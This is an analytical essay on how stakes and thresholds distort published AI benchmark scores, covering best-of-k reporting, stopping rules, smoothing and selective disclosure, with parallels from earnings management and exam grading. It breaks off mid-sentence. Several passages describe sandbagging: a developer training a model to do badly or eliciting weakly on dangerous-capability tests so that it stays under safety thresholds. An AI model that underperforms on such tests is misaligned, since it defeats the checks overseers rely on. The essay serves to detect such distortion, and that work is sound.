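# How stakes and thresholds distort reported AI benchmark scores

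## What benchmark series measure and what now depends on them

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI models, with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for grading the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and developers publish the results when they release a new model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community typically picks as its shared basis for comparison. The metric turns a model's answers on the test into a single number.

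Benchmark results have influenced AI funding for decades. As Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts, poor results on a speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding. A neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 revived the field. Benchmark results now also bear on company safety policies and European law, so a score can help or hurt a developer in more ways than before.

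### From answers to a score

On a multiple-choice test, a script compares each of the model's answers with a key and marks it 1 or 0. The score is the average of the marks. On a programming test, the script runs the model's code and checks whether it works.

Before running a benchmark, testers choose how many worked examples to put in the prompt, whether the model reasons at length before answering, and how many attempts count. Tests in which the model carries out a long task also need a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory. Elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do, can change a score considerably, so a score describes the model together with its set-up. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) note in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro,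 a broad test of academic knowledge, came from elaborate set-ups such as best-of-eight answering with 32 worked examples in the prompt.

Scores for successive models on the same test form a benchmark series. A single test rarely stays useful for long, because models approach its ceiling and their scores become too close to distinguish them. Long series therefore often link several tests into one index.

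### Why a score has chance error

Suppose a model answers 80% of 198 questions correctly. (GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of very hard science questions, has 198.) Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of questions that could have gone into it. What one wants to know is the model's average over the whole pool. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured score, is then

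√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/198) ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from roughly 74% to 86%.

Part of that error comes from which questions are on the test. The rest comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random and can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Successive models in a series face the same questions, so an easy set tends to raise all their scores and largely cancels out when comparing releases, but run-to-run randomness does not. In Miller's worked case, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, this randomness makes up two thirds of the variance. On 198 questions, it produces a standard error of about 2.9 points in each score and about 4.1 points in the difference between two releases. Real models are probably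 more consistent than that, but scores from single runs should still fluctuate somewhat even if capability improves at a steady rate.

Developers can legitimately reduce the random variation in benchmark scores by averaging several answers to each question. In Miller's case, using six answers per question cuts the total variance by five ninths. A developer who does this will publish a smoother and more accurate series than one who runs each test once.

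A small lead can also be due to chance. For two models scoring near 80% on 198 questions, the usual significance test requires a gap of about 8 points if it treats their scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to about 5.6 points if their results have a correlation of 0.5. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for model tests, re-analysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

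The simple formula can also understate the standard error. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of them together. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The formula is also less reliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. A model that answers all 20 questions on a test correctly gets a standard error of zero, even though 20 questions are too few to establish its true score with certainty. This matters in practice because specialised tests of advanced abilities often have only tens to hundreds of questions.

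### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Incentives push scores in one direction, unlike chance error, which raises them as often as it lowers them. Social scientists described this problem long before language models existed. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control (Goodhart's law). Later that decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it is meant to measure (Campbell's law).

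David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018. For benchmarks they amount to this:

- Regressional: whoever picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest, since every score mixes capability with error.
- Extremal: a score that tracks capability over the familiar range may stop tracking it at levels nobody has seen before.
- Causal: raising a score does nothing for capability if the two only went together because of some common cause.
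- Adversarial: people with other aims learn to produce the score because they know that someone selects on it.

Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to game the measure. If a developer trains ten versions of a model in good faith and releases the one with the highest score, that score will still, on average, slightly overstate the model's ability.

### Three stakes that pull in different directions

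A stake is any gain or loss that depends on a reported score, the figure a developer publishes for its own model. The familiar stake is marketing, which rewards high capability scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to do well on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Such spending suggests how much a high score is worth to a developer, though it does not by itself distort scores.

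A safety pass mark, by contrast, rewards good behaviour. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes a safety test called AILuminate, which measures how well a system resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. Developers want high scores on this test too, but a model could get one by refusing nearly everything.

Dangerous-capability thresholds reverse the incentive to score high. The tests for these thresholds assess whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. If a high score brings costly safeguards or a delayed release, the developer is better off with a low one. It can get a low score by training the model to do badly or, less visibly, by putting little effort into elicitation. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

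Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation offers some protection against weak elicitation, because customers read the same benchmarks and would take a low score as a sign of a weak model. That seems right for general tests such as GPQA Diamond, but the protection seems much weaker for a test of weapons knowledge, since few customers choose a model for its score on one. They also concede that tests of long tasks leave more room for weak elicitation than question-and-answer tests, where a regulator can prescribe the procedure in detail.

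These stakes also overlap. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which scores on safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that firms that sell AI help design the evaluations, and that the same results serve as advertising, a tool of governance, and evidence for or against regulation.

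### What company policies attach to a score

Many large developers have published safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, compared the twelve that existed in March 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, but all twelve provided for revision, so that number may have changed since.

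Most of these thresholds are described in words. One in Anthropic's policy, for example, concerned the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons of mass destruction. No test score is equivalent to that, so staff judge whether a model has reached the threshold by looking at scores along with other evidence, such as trials in which novices work with the model's help. Microsoft's framework explicitly used qualitative thresholds for flexibility. METR singled out xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

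Where distortion is likely to appear depends on how the score is used. If a fixed score triggers a safeguard, pressure to change the outcome falls on the score. If a committee weighs the score against other factors, that pressure can fall on the committee instead, and the published scores may look normal.

### What European law attaches to a score

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Vanschoren, writing as an outside expert, says the label carries substantial economic and operational consequences. No benchmark score triggers the label automatically. Under the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to fall into this class, when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According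 to the Commission's *Recital 111* page, training compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act entered into force, and benchmarks should supplement it.

Under Article 51(1)(a), high-impact capabilities are evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmarks and capability evaluations. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the legal text, under which the Commission "shall take into account" all the criteria. The Commission still has discretion over the decision, because the law sets no pass mark on any benchmark. Article 51(3) provides for the Commission to amend the compute threshold and add to the benchmarks as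 technology changes.

A score can also matter after a model has crossed the compute threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the Commission's 2025 guidelines let a company contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. The company bears the burden of proof, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so low scores can help its case.

Hobbhahn and colleagues have proposed what an actual score threshold might look like. They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's research service, and the Commission has not endorsed the proposal. They took results for more than 30 models on four tests and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. They multiply each test score, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, by a weight: 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for the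 hard mathematics problems of MATH level 5 and 1.98 for the short programming tasks of HumanEval. A model's total is the sum of these weighted scores minus 5.25.

As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99, the total for OpenAI's GPT-4o. For a model that scores 50% on GPQA Diamond, one standard error from a single run is about 3.6 points, enough to shift the total by 0.12. The proposal would average three runs to reduce the part of this error that varies between runs. It would also let a regulator's own result override the company's if the regulator got substantially better performance from the model using the same methods. A cheaper first stage would exclude any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, so a company that wants to avoid the label would be better off with a score of 64% than 66%.

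### Four ways a series can go wrong

Scores can be inaccurate in several ways, which an invented example helps distinguish. One developer releases six models. A neutral laboratory runs the same test many times on each model, and the top row shows the averages. The other rows show what the developer might publish.

| Series | Six scores | Average | Steps between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral measurement | 50, 58, 57, 66, 69, 75 | 62.5 | +8, −1, +9, +3, +6 |
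| Inflation | 54, 62, 61, 70, 73, 79 | 66.5 | +8, −1, +9, +3, +6 |
| Smoothing | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 | 62.5 | +5, +5, +5, +5, +5 |
| Bunching at 60 | 50, 60, 61, 66, 69, 75 | 63.5 | +10, +1, +5, +3, +6 |
| Selective reporting | 50, 58, (none), 66, 69, 75 | 63.6 | +8, +8, +3, +6 |

A reported score is inflated when it is higher than the average that neutral, repeated measurement would give. Here every score is inflated by 4 points, so the curve moves up but keeps its shape, including the dip at the third model.

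Smoothing means reporting scores so that they vary less from release to release than the underlying capability does. In the smoothed series, the dip is gone and all the steps are equal, but the average is unchanged because the developer understated two models and overstated two others. Marketing alone gives a developer little reason to understate a score, but one might do so to look predictable or to hold back some of the gain for the next launch.

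Bunching is an excess of values just on the favourable side of a threshold, with a shortage on the other side. The bunching row shows what could happen if buyers required a score of at least 60. The 58 and the 57 become 60 and 61, and the scores that nobody needed to change stay the same. If the threshold were instead a score of 65 at which costly safeguards began, the favourable side would be below it, and the 66 might become a 64.

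In the last row, every published number is accurate, but the developer never released a result for the third model. Selective reporting means publishing some runs, settings, models or tests and leaving out others because of their results. It is a practice that can produce any of the other three, which are patterns in the numbers. Best-of-k reporting, a common form, means running k versions of a test and publishing only the most favourable result. This inflates the score even though every published figure is accurate.

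An outsider who sees only the published row of scores will struggle to tell these cases apart. Evenly sized steps could come from smoothing, careful averaging or steady progress. Finding out which requires an independent score, meaning one for the same model and test from someone other than the developer. Published scores alone can reveal bunching, but only when there are many of them around one threshold, and six are far too few.

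## What theory predicts when a threshold depends on a score

A developer might run the same test five times on one model and get 59, 61, 57, 63 and 60. All five are real results, but which one the public sees depends on what the developer wants to achieve with it.

A developer that wants only accuracy tries to report a score r as close as possible to c, the average the model would reach over endless runs. Statisticians usually express this as minimising the expected squared error, E[(r − c)²], which is the report's squared bias plus its variance. If the runs are independent, with mean c and equal variance, their average has no bias, and its variance is that of one run divided by the number of runs. The accurate report here is 60, the average of the five runs, with a standard error of 1.0 (their standard deviation of 2.24 divided by √5). This standard error covers only run-to-run variation.

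Suppose the developer now has a stake in the result. It gains b for every point it reports, and a further prize B if the reported score reaches a threshold T. If the developer can publish any single run, the same five results lead to different reports.

| What depends on the score | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60, with a standard error of 1.0 |
| Sales rise with every point | 63 |
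| Buyers require at least 61 | 61 or 63 |
| Costly safeguards begin at 58 | 57 |

In the third row, 61 and 63 earn the same prize. A developer would prefer to report 61 only if exaggeration carries a penalty, such as the risk that someone else repeats the test. Suppose the penalty is (d/2)(r − m)², where r is the reported score and m is the honest average, so that it grows faster the further the report strays from m. If every point earns b, the developer does best by reporting m + b/d. Every model's score is then inflated by the same amount, b/d, and the series moves up without changing shape.

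A prize for reaching T has a different effect. If nothing else depends on the score, lifting a model to T is worthwhile only when (d/2)(T − m)² is less than B, meaning the model is less than √(2B/d) short of T. With d = 1 and B = 8, that distance is 4 points. The result is bunching, in which all models less than 4 points short get a reported score of exactly T and no scores remain just below it. This simple theory predicts inflation in one case and bunching in the other, but it does not predict general smoothing, which would need another explanation.

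### Publishing the best of several runs

Suppose each run follows a normal distribution with mean c and standard deviation σ. One run falls below a value x with probability Φ((x − c)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The highest of k independent runs falls below x only if all of them do, so its probability is the same expression raised to the power k. The expected best run is then c + σe, where

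e = k ∫ z Φ(z)^(k−1) φ(z) dz

and φ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of this integral, for a run of any rank. Chen and Tyler (1999) offer a shortcut that needs no integration: e is close to Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/k)). For the spread of the best run, there is a similar formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The table applies these results to a test on which single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points.

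| Runs (k) | Lift, in standard deviations | Spread, relative to one run | Inflation in points | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

The first few extra runs cause most of the inflation in the reported score. Going from one run to ten adds 3.1 points, and ten more add only about 0.7.

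Best-of-ten scores are less accurate than the score from a single run, although their steadiness might make them look carefully measured. Their typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is about 3.3 points, compared with 2 for a single run and 0.6 for the average of the same ten runs.

The spread shrinks because the normal distribution has a thin upper tail, so very high runs are rare and the best of ten usually lands in a narrow band. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the effect of selection depends on this tail. With normal noise, an evaluator who knows k learns more from the best of k draws than from one random draw, because the evaluator can subtract the expected lift and the remaining spread is narrower. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, selection makes the evaluator worse off. The best of ten exponential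 draws has a spread about 1.24 times that of a single draw, so best-of-k reporting would make the scores noisier.

A developer can also pick the best of several model variants instead of the best of several runs of one model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In the simulation, a developer who privately tests 20 variants and publishes the best gains about 50 rating points on average. By the formula above, that gain implies that the variants' ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points.

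But variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which limits the gain. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, selection can work only on the part of the variation they do not share, so the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a standard deviation of 2 points and ρ = 0.5, the best of ten gains 2.2 points instead of 3.1, and its spread is 1.6 instead of 1.2. The right value of ρ is hard to determine. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured it for a family of small models trained from the same base. They got 0.46 if individual questions are redrawn and 0.92 if whole subjects in one of the tests are redrawn. In the example above, the gain would be 2.3 points with the first value and 0.9 with the second.

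Outsiders rarely know k either, so Yang and Chen work backwards from a published lead over a rival and calculate how many hidden variants there could be before the lead stopped being statistical evidence. In one illustration, a lead holds for up to 17 variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. It would not hold for 27, the number of Llama 4 variants Meta reportedly tested privately before a release.

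The same calculation applies in reverse to a developer trying to stay under a threshold. The lowest of ten runs averages 3.1 points below the true average, again with a spread of 1.2. If safeguards begin at a score of 58 and the model's true average is 60, a single run has about a 16% chance of scoring below 58, while the chance that at least one of ten runs does is 82%.

Publishing the lowest run on a danger test would look odd to anyone who knew how many runs there were. There is good reason to report the highest, because a person who wants to misuse a model can try many times, which makes the model's best performance the relevant measure. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the result of such tests as the highest level of danger that any of them detects. This result is a lower bound on the true level, and weaker testing lowers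 it further.

In their model, each level of danger has a detection rate. If that rate is a constant s per point, an AI model that has passed a threshold by x points escapes detection with probability e^(−sx). With s = 0.5, tests miss a model 2 points past the threshold 37% of the time. Halving the testing effort, so that s = 0.25, raises this to 61%. A developer that wants a low result can therefore make one more likely by testing less, without hiding any runs. A developer that tests less because it lacks time or expertise would produce the same shortfall in good faith.

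Best-of-k reporting also has a limited effect on the shape of a series. Suppose capability rises by steps with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each score adds run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Because each measured step is the difference between two noisy scores, the variance of the measured steps is 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. If each reported score is the best of ten runs, the variance falls by 22%, to about 18.8. It can't fall below 16, because selecting the best run reduces only the noise. A series of best-of-ten scores therefore looks smoother than a series of single runs, but this is not smoothing as defined earlier.

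### Stopping when the threshold is met

A developer doesn't have to fix the number of runs in advance. It can keep testing until one run reaches T, then publish that run and stop, just as researchers might stop once they beat a record.

If the threshold T is 62 and single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the published score is a draw from the part of the normal distribution above 62, whatever the model's true average.

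| True average | Expected number of runs | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 44 | 62.7 |
| 60 | 6 | 63.1 |
| 61 | 3 | 63.3 |

Models that differ by 3 points now look about half a point apart. This does more harm than best-of-k reporting with a known k, which adds the same amount to every model's score and so preserves the gaps. Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar general result that, with normal noise, selecting the maximum helps an evaluator, while cutting off the distribution harms one.

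The number of runs required limits when this method is practical. Few developers would pay for 44 runs of a long agent test to get one passing score, though 44 runs of a short multiple-choice test could be affordable. If the developer had to publish the average of every run up to the stopping point, that average would include the failed runs, and the gain would be much smaller.

Scores just above T can also come from an ordinary product decision. A company may train a model until it meets a specification and then release it. In that case the model's capability really is just above T, and an independent test would confirm that.

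### Holding back gains

Smoothing in the strict sense requires a developer to under-report some improvements and release them later. A simple model has it move only a fraction a of the way from its last report to the current true capability:

r(t) = r(t−1) + a[c(t) − r(t−1)]

The economist John Lintner proposed a formula of this type in 1956 for company dividends, which Lambrecht and Myers explain follow current income in smoothed form. With a = 0.5, the neutral series from the earlier example, 50, 58, 57, 66, 69, 75, becomes 50, 54, 55.5, 60.8, 64.9, 69.9. This removes the dip and the jumps of 8 and 9 points, but leaves the last reported score about 5 points too low.

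To find the general effect, subtract the equation for one release from the equation for the next. Each reported step then equals a times the latest true step plus (1 − a) times the previous reported step. Let the true steps be independent with variance V, and let W be the variance of the reported steps once the series has settled down. Then

W = a²V + (1 − a)²W, so W = V × a/(2 − a).

For a = 0.5, reported steps have one third of the true variance. Successive reported steps have a correlation of 1 − a, which is also 0.5, because each improvement is spread over several reports. Ordinary measurement noise makes the correlation negative. It is about −0.17 in the example with real steps of 4 points and noise of 2, because a lucky score tends to make the step up to it larger and the next step smaller.

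But when capability rises by an average of g points per release, holding back makes the reported scores trail it by g(1 − a)/a points. With a = 0.5, the developer always advertises one release's worth of progress less than it has made.

Research on company accounts suggests why a developer might accept that cost. In *A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1995) assume that managers want to keep their jobs and avoid interference, and that whoever judges them gives recent performance more weight than older performance. An excellent year then protects a manager only briefly, and part of its income would help the manager more in a later bad year. So managers have an incentive to shift income from good periods to bad ones, which makes reported income vary less than real income.

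The analogy with AI holds only in part. A developer can hold back a gain by leaving a capability out of this release and including it in the next. But it can't easily report a future gain early, because next year's model has no scores yet, and it can hide a real dip only by inflating or omitting a score. Holding back a gain also becomes less useful if a rival releases a better model first. The theory therefore seems to apply best to a developer with a comfortable lead, or to one whose regulators or investors react badly to surprises.

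Acharya and Lambrecht (2014), in *A Theory of Income Smoothing When Insiders Know More Than Outsiders*, put more weight on expectations. In their model, managers know the firm's true income, while shareholders estimate it from noisy sales figures and intervene if they get less than their share of that estimate. Managers therefore pay out what shareholders expect and absorb the difference. They also produce less than they should to keep expectations down. The lost output is greater in booms, so real output varies less too. An AI developer might similarly keep expectations down by releasing a weaker model than it could. The published score would then be accurate, and an independent test of the released model would find nothing wrong.

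The shareholders in this model also adjust slowly, simply because their data are noisy. They update their estimate with a Kalman filter, a standard method that moves the estimate only part of the way towards each new reading, and less far when the data are noisier. If capability grows by independent steps, the best fraction to move is one half only when the variance of the measurement error is twice that of the true steps. If the steps have a standard deviation of 4 points and the measurement error has one of 2, the best fraction is 83%.

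An honest estimate of this kind lags behind capability, just as a held-back report does. But its steps vary as much as the true steps and are uncorrelated with one another, because noise in the estimate offsets the effect of the lag. Small, positively correlated steps therefore need another explanation, though it may still be harmless. For example, an index that averages each model with its predecessor halves the variance of the steps and gives consecutive steps a correlation of 0.5. Frequent interim releases can also divide one real advance into several similar steps.

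### Why silence should count as bad news

All of these tactics depend on what the audience infers about the results it doesn't see. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller with verifiable information will reveal it even if not forced to.

Suppose models have a quality from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and developers can publish the true figure or say nothing. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Buyers would then know that silence means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a developer with a 3 would publish too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a developer with a 2 would also publish. Only a developer with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers would correctly take silence to mean a 1.

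For benchmarks, this means readers should count a missing test against the developer, especially if its previous release included that test. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a salesman with a chart that favours one furnace. A sensible customer would wonder about the charts he didn't show. The argument also applies to repeated runs. In Di Tillio and colleagues' model, a researcher who can't commit to withholding data ends up disclosing every draw.

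The argument depends on demanding conditions, and several of them seem doubtful for AI scores. Disclosure has to be cheap and verifiable. Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information, because otherwise a developer with a bad result can pass for one who never ran the test. Developers are then also tempted to skip the test. When k is secret, readers cannot tell how many results are missing.

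Buyers must also be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested whether people are in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. In their main sessions, 324 people played a game in which senders could reveal the true value of a secret number from 1 to 5 or stay silent. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, while receivers earned more for guessing accurately. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. Silence increased their earnings because receivers guessed too high when the number wasn't revealed.

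Over 45 rounds, players' behaviour reached the predicted outcome only when they learned the true number after every round. General statistics about how often senders disclosed each number were not enough. Readers of benchmark results seldom learn what a missing score was, since an unpublished score usually stays unpublished, so they are unlikely to be fully sceptical when scores are missing.

Some sellers keep quiet even when their results are good. Jin and colleagues mention an argument by Grubb from 2011 that a firm may withhold good news today because publishing it would make silence harder to explain later. A developer that reports the same test for every release faces this difficulty if it later wants to leave the test out. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can also be safest when the sender does not know whether its audience wants a high or a low figure. For example, a high score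 on a test of cyberattack skills may impress security customers but worry a regulator.

*No news is good news* models how firms disclose information when they risk lawsuits. Investors in the model expect firms to reveal negative information, so they reward firms that say nothing. Similarly, if developers must announce when an AI model crosses a danger threshold, the public will take silence to mean that none has, but that inference is only as reliable as the developers' testing.

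### Incentives can also make scores more erratic

Distortion can make scores noisier as well as smoother. Reporting the best of k runs reduces noise if k stays the same, but developers may test one model once and another 20 times. If each release is equally likely to get either treatment, and single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise variance rises from 4 to about 6. This is because models tested 20 times gain 3.7 points on average while the others gain none, which adds more variation than selection removes.

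Extra runs can shrink or widen the reported gap between two models, depending on which model gets them. Suppose a model with a true average of 64 gets one run and a weaker model with a true average of 60 gets 20. Their expected reported scores are 64 and 63.7, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 0.3. If the developer instead gives the 20 runs to the stronger model and one to the weaker, the expected scores are 67.7 and 60, and the gap grows to 7.7 points.

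A new set-up can have a similar effect. If a better scaffold adds 5 points at the fourth release of the neutral series, the score rises from 57 to 71 instead of from 57 to 66. Later scores also include the 5 points, so the series has one large step, 5 points of which came from the scaffold.

Training on the test can cause an even larger jump. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) model a developer who wants first place on a leaderboard and chooses which of its tasks to include in training. First place works like a moving threshold, since T is the best rival's score. They applied this analysis to 24 difficult reasoning tasks and 4,507 AI models. The typical model would need to train on 13 tasks to come first on a leaderboard that averages scores, and on 22 if the leaderboard ranks models by how many rivals they beat on each task. A developer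 who did this could move a middling model directly to first place, causing a sudden jump in the resulting series.

A threshold that triggers safeguards can also delay a jump in published scores and make it bigger. Suppose the safeguards begin at 65 and two models have neutral scores of 66 and 69. The developer uses weak elicitation to keep both at 64. The next model scores 75, which is too high for weak elicitation to bring below the threshold. The published series is 50, 58, 57, 64, 64, 75, and the variance of its steps is two thirds higher than in the neutral series. A check for unusually smooth progress would miss this case, but the two scores of 64 are worth checking because they fall just under the threshold.

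Each mechanism therefore leaves its own pattern, and each pattern can arise without any attempt to mislead.

| Mechanism | Predicted signature | Innocent cause of the same signature |
|---|---|---|
| Best of k runs, with k constant | Scores above independent ones by a similar amount each time; less noise | The developer knows how to get the most from its own model |
| Lowest run or weak elicitation on a danger test | Scores below independent ones, mostly near the threshold | Too little time or expertise for thorough testing |
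| Testing until a run reaches T | Many scores just above T and few just below; independent scores are lower | None if independent scores are lower; otherwise, training until the model meets a specification |
| Holding back gains | Small steps with positive correlation; reports trail independent scores | An index that averages successive models |
| Releasing a weaker model than possible | Small steps; independent scores agree with published ones | Steady progress or frequent interim releases |
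| Leaving out bad results | Missing tests or models, mostly where independent scores are poor | The test had become too easy or had faulty questions |
| Unequal numbers of tries or a new set-up | Uneven steps that coincide with changes in testing | Larger test budgets or better tools |
| Staying under T until a jump is unavoidable | A plateau just below T, then a large step | A real breakthrough, or tests too coarse to register gradual gains |

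## Evidence from official statistics, accounting and school exams

Company accounts, school exams and pollution records contain many thousands of figures that people reported against fixed thresholds, so researchers can check them for the bunching that theory predicts. Detecting smoothing requires other methods, which economists have developed for national statistics and hedge funds.

### Company profits around zero

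A company that reports a small profit rather than a small loss can expect employees to demand less, suppliers and lenders to offer better terms, and shareholders to value it more highly. A manager about to report a small loss therefore has a strong reason to turn it into a small profit.

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for signs of earnings management in the distribution of reported profits. They divided each company's profit by its market value, so that large and small companies were comparable, and counted the companies in each narrow interval. If nobody manages profits, the counts should change gradually from one interval to the next. The density test checks for this by comparing the count in each interval with the counts in its two neighbours.

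Take an invented sample of 10,000 companies, with intervals half a percent of market value wide. The two intervals below zero contain 300 and 260 companies, and the two above it contain 520 and 480. For the interval of small losses, the expected count is the average of its neighbours, (300 + 520)/2 = 410, so 150 companies are missing. Dividing the gap by its approximate standard error gives the standardised difference:

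z = (n − m)/√[Np(1 − p) + ¼Nq(1 − q)]

Here n is the count in the interval, m is the average count of its two neighbours and N is the sample size. The interval holds a share p of the sample, and the two neighbours together hold a share q. The result is −7.1 for small losses and +5.8 for small profits. Values beyond about ±2 would be unusual in a smooth distribution.

The test is better at detecting a kink than at measuring it. A straight line from 300 to 480 passes through 360 and 420, so only about 100 companies seem to have moved across zero. The test gives a gap of 150 because it compares each distorted interval with an average that includes the other. It can also produce a false positive at the peak of a distribution. If three adjacent intervals contain 400, 500 and 400 companies, the middle one has a z of +3.9 even if every company reported honestly.

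Burgstahler and Dichev found that unusually few companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They found the same pattern in year-to-year changes in earnings, with few small declines and many small increases. Companies seemed to achieve the increases through operating cash flow and changes in working capital, which includes stock and unpaid bills.

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that researchers may create the kink themselves when they prepare the data. One possible cause is dividing earnings by share price or market value (scaling), because investors price profitable and loss-making companies differently. Suppose a company that loses 5 cents a share has a share price of $10, while one that earns 5 cents a share has a price of $20. After scaling, the loss is −0.5% of the share price and the profit is 0.25%. Small losses then lie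 further from zero than small profits, which leaves a gap just below zero.

Sample selection could have a similar effect. Some studies include only companies that stock analysts follow, and if analysts tend to ignore companies that lose money, small losses will be scarce in the sample. When Durtschi and Easton plotted profits in plain dollars, grouped into $100,000 intervals, the kink disappeared. They concluded that the shape of the distribution is not in itself evidence of earnings management.

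Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that $100,000 is the wrong width for most companies. They sorted about 150,000 annual results from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by market value. The median company was worth $7.5 million in the lowest group and almost $2 billion in the highest.

Few managers of a $7.5 million company can shift its profit by $100,000, so most companies in the interval just below zero are too far from zero to reach it. Managers of a $2 billion company can shift much more, so the missing losses are spread over many intervals and no single one looks empty. Burgstahler and Chuk instead used widths of $20,000, $100,000, $500,000 and $2.5 million for the four groups. The kink was then highly significant in all four, though they treat the smallest group as inconclusive because its peak is at zero. Scaling cannot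 have caused these kinks, because the profits were in unscaled dollars.

Burgstahler was defending his own earlier finding, but other evidence supports him. Burgstahler and Chuk cite a 2013 study by Gilliam and colleagues, which found that the kink disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American financial reporting. Durtschi and Easton's explanations would not predict this, because the effects of scaling and selection did not change at the same time. Harvey, Rajgopal and their co-authors (2013) also surveyed 169 finance chiefs, who believed that about 20% of companies misrepresent their performance in any given period, typically by 10% of earnings per share.

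The kink seems to be real, but it does not show which companies managed their profits or how. A company can raise its reported profit by changing an accounting estimate, or by postponing a repair and actually spending less that year. Researchers in one study could not confirm that the kink was caused mainly by discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments over which managers have most control. Degiannakis et al. (2023) mention two other proposed explanations, tax effects and the way earnings naturally change over time.

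### Exam scores at the pass mark

New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents, provide stronger evidence. The marking rules show which scores teachers could most easily have changed, and the state later reformed those rules.

Students had to pass five core exams to graduate. The pass mark was 65 for a Regents Diploma and, for older cohorts, 55 for a more basic diploma. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,629,910 core exams that 514,632 New York City students took between the school years 2003–04 and 2009–10. It counted only first attempts, because resits could produce an excess of passes without any manipulation.

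Their method estimates how the whole distribution would have looked if teachers had ignored the pass marks:

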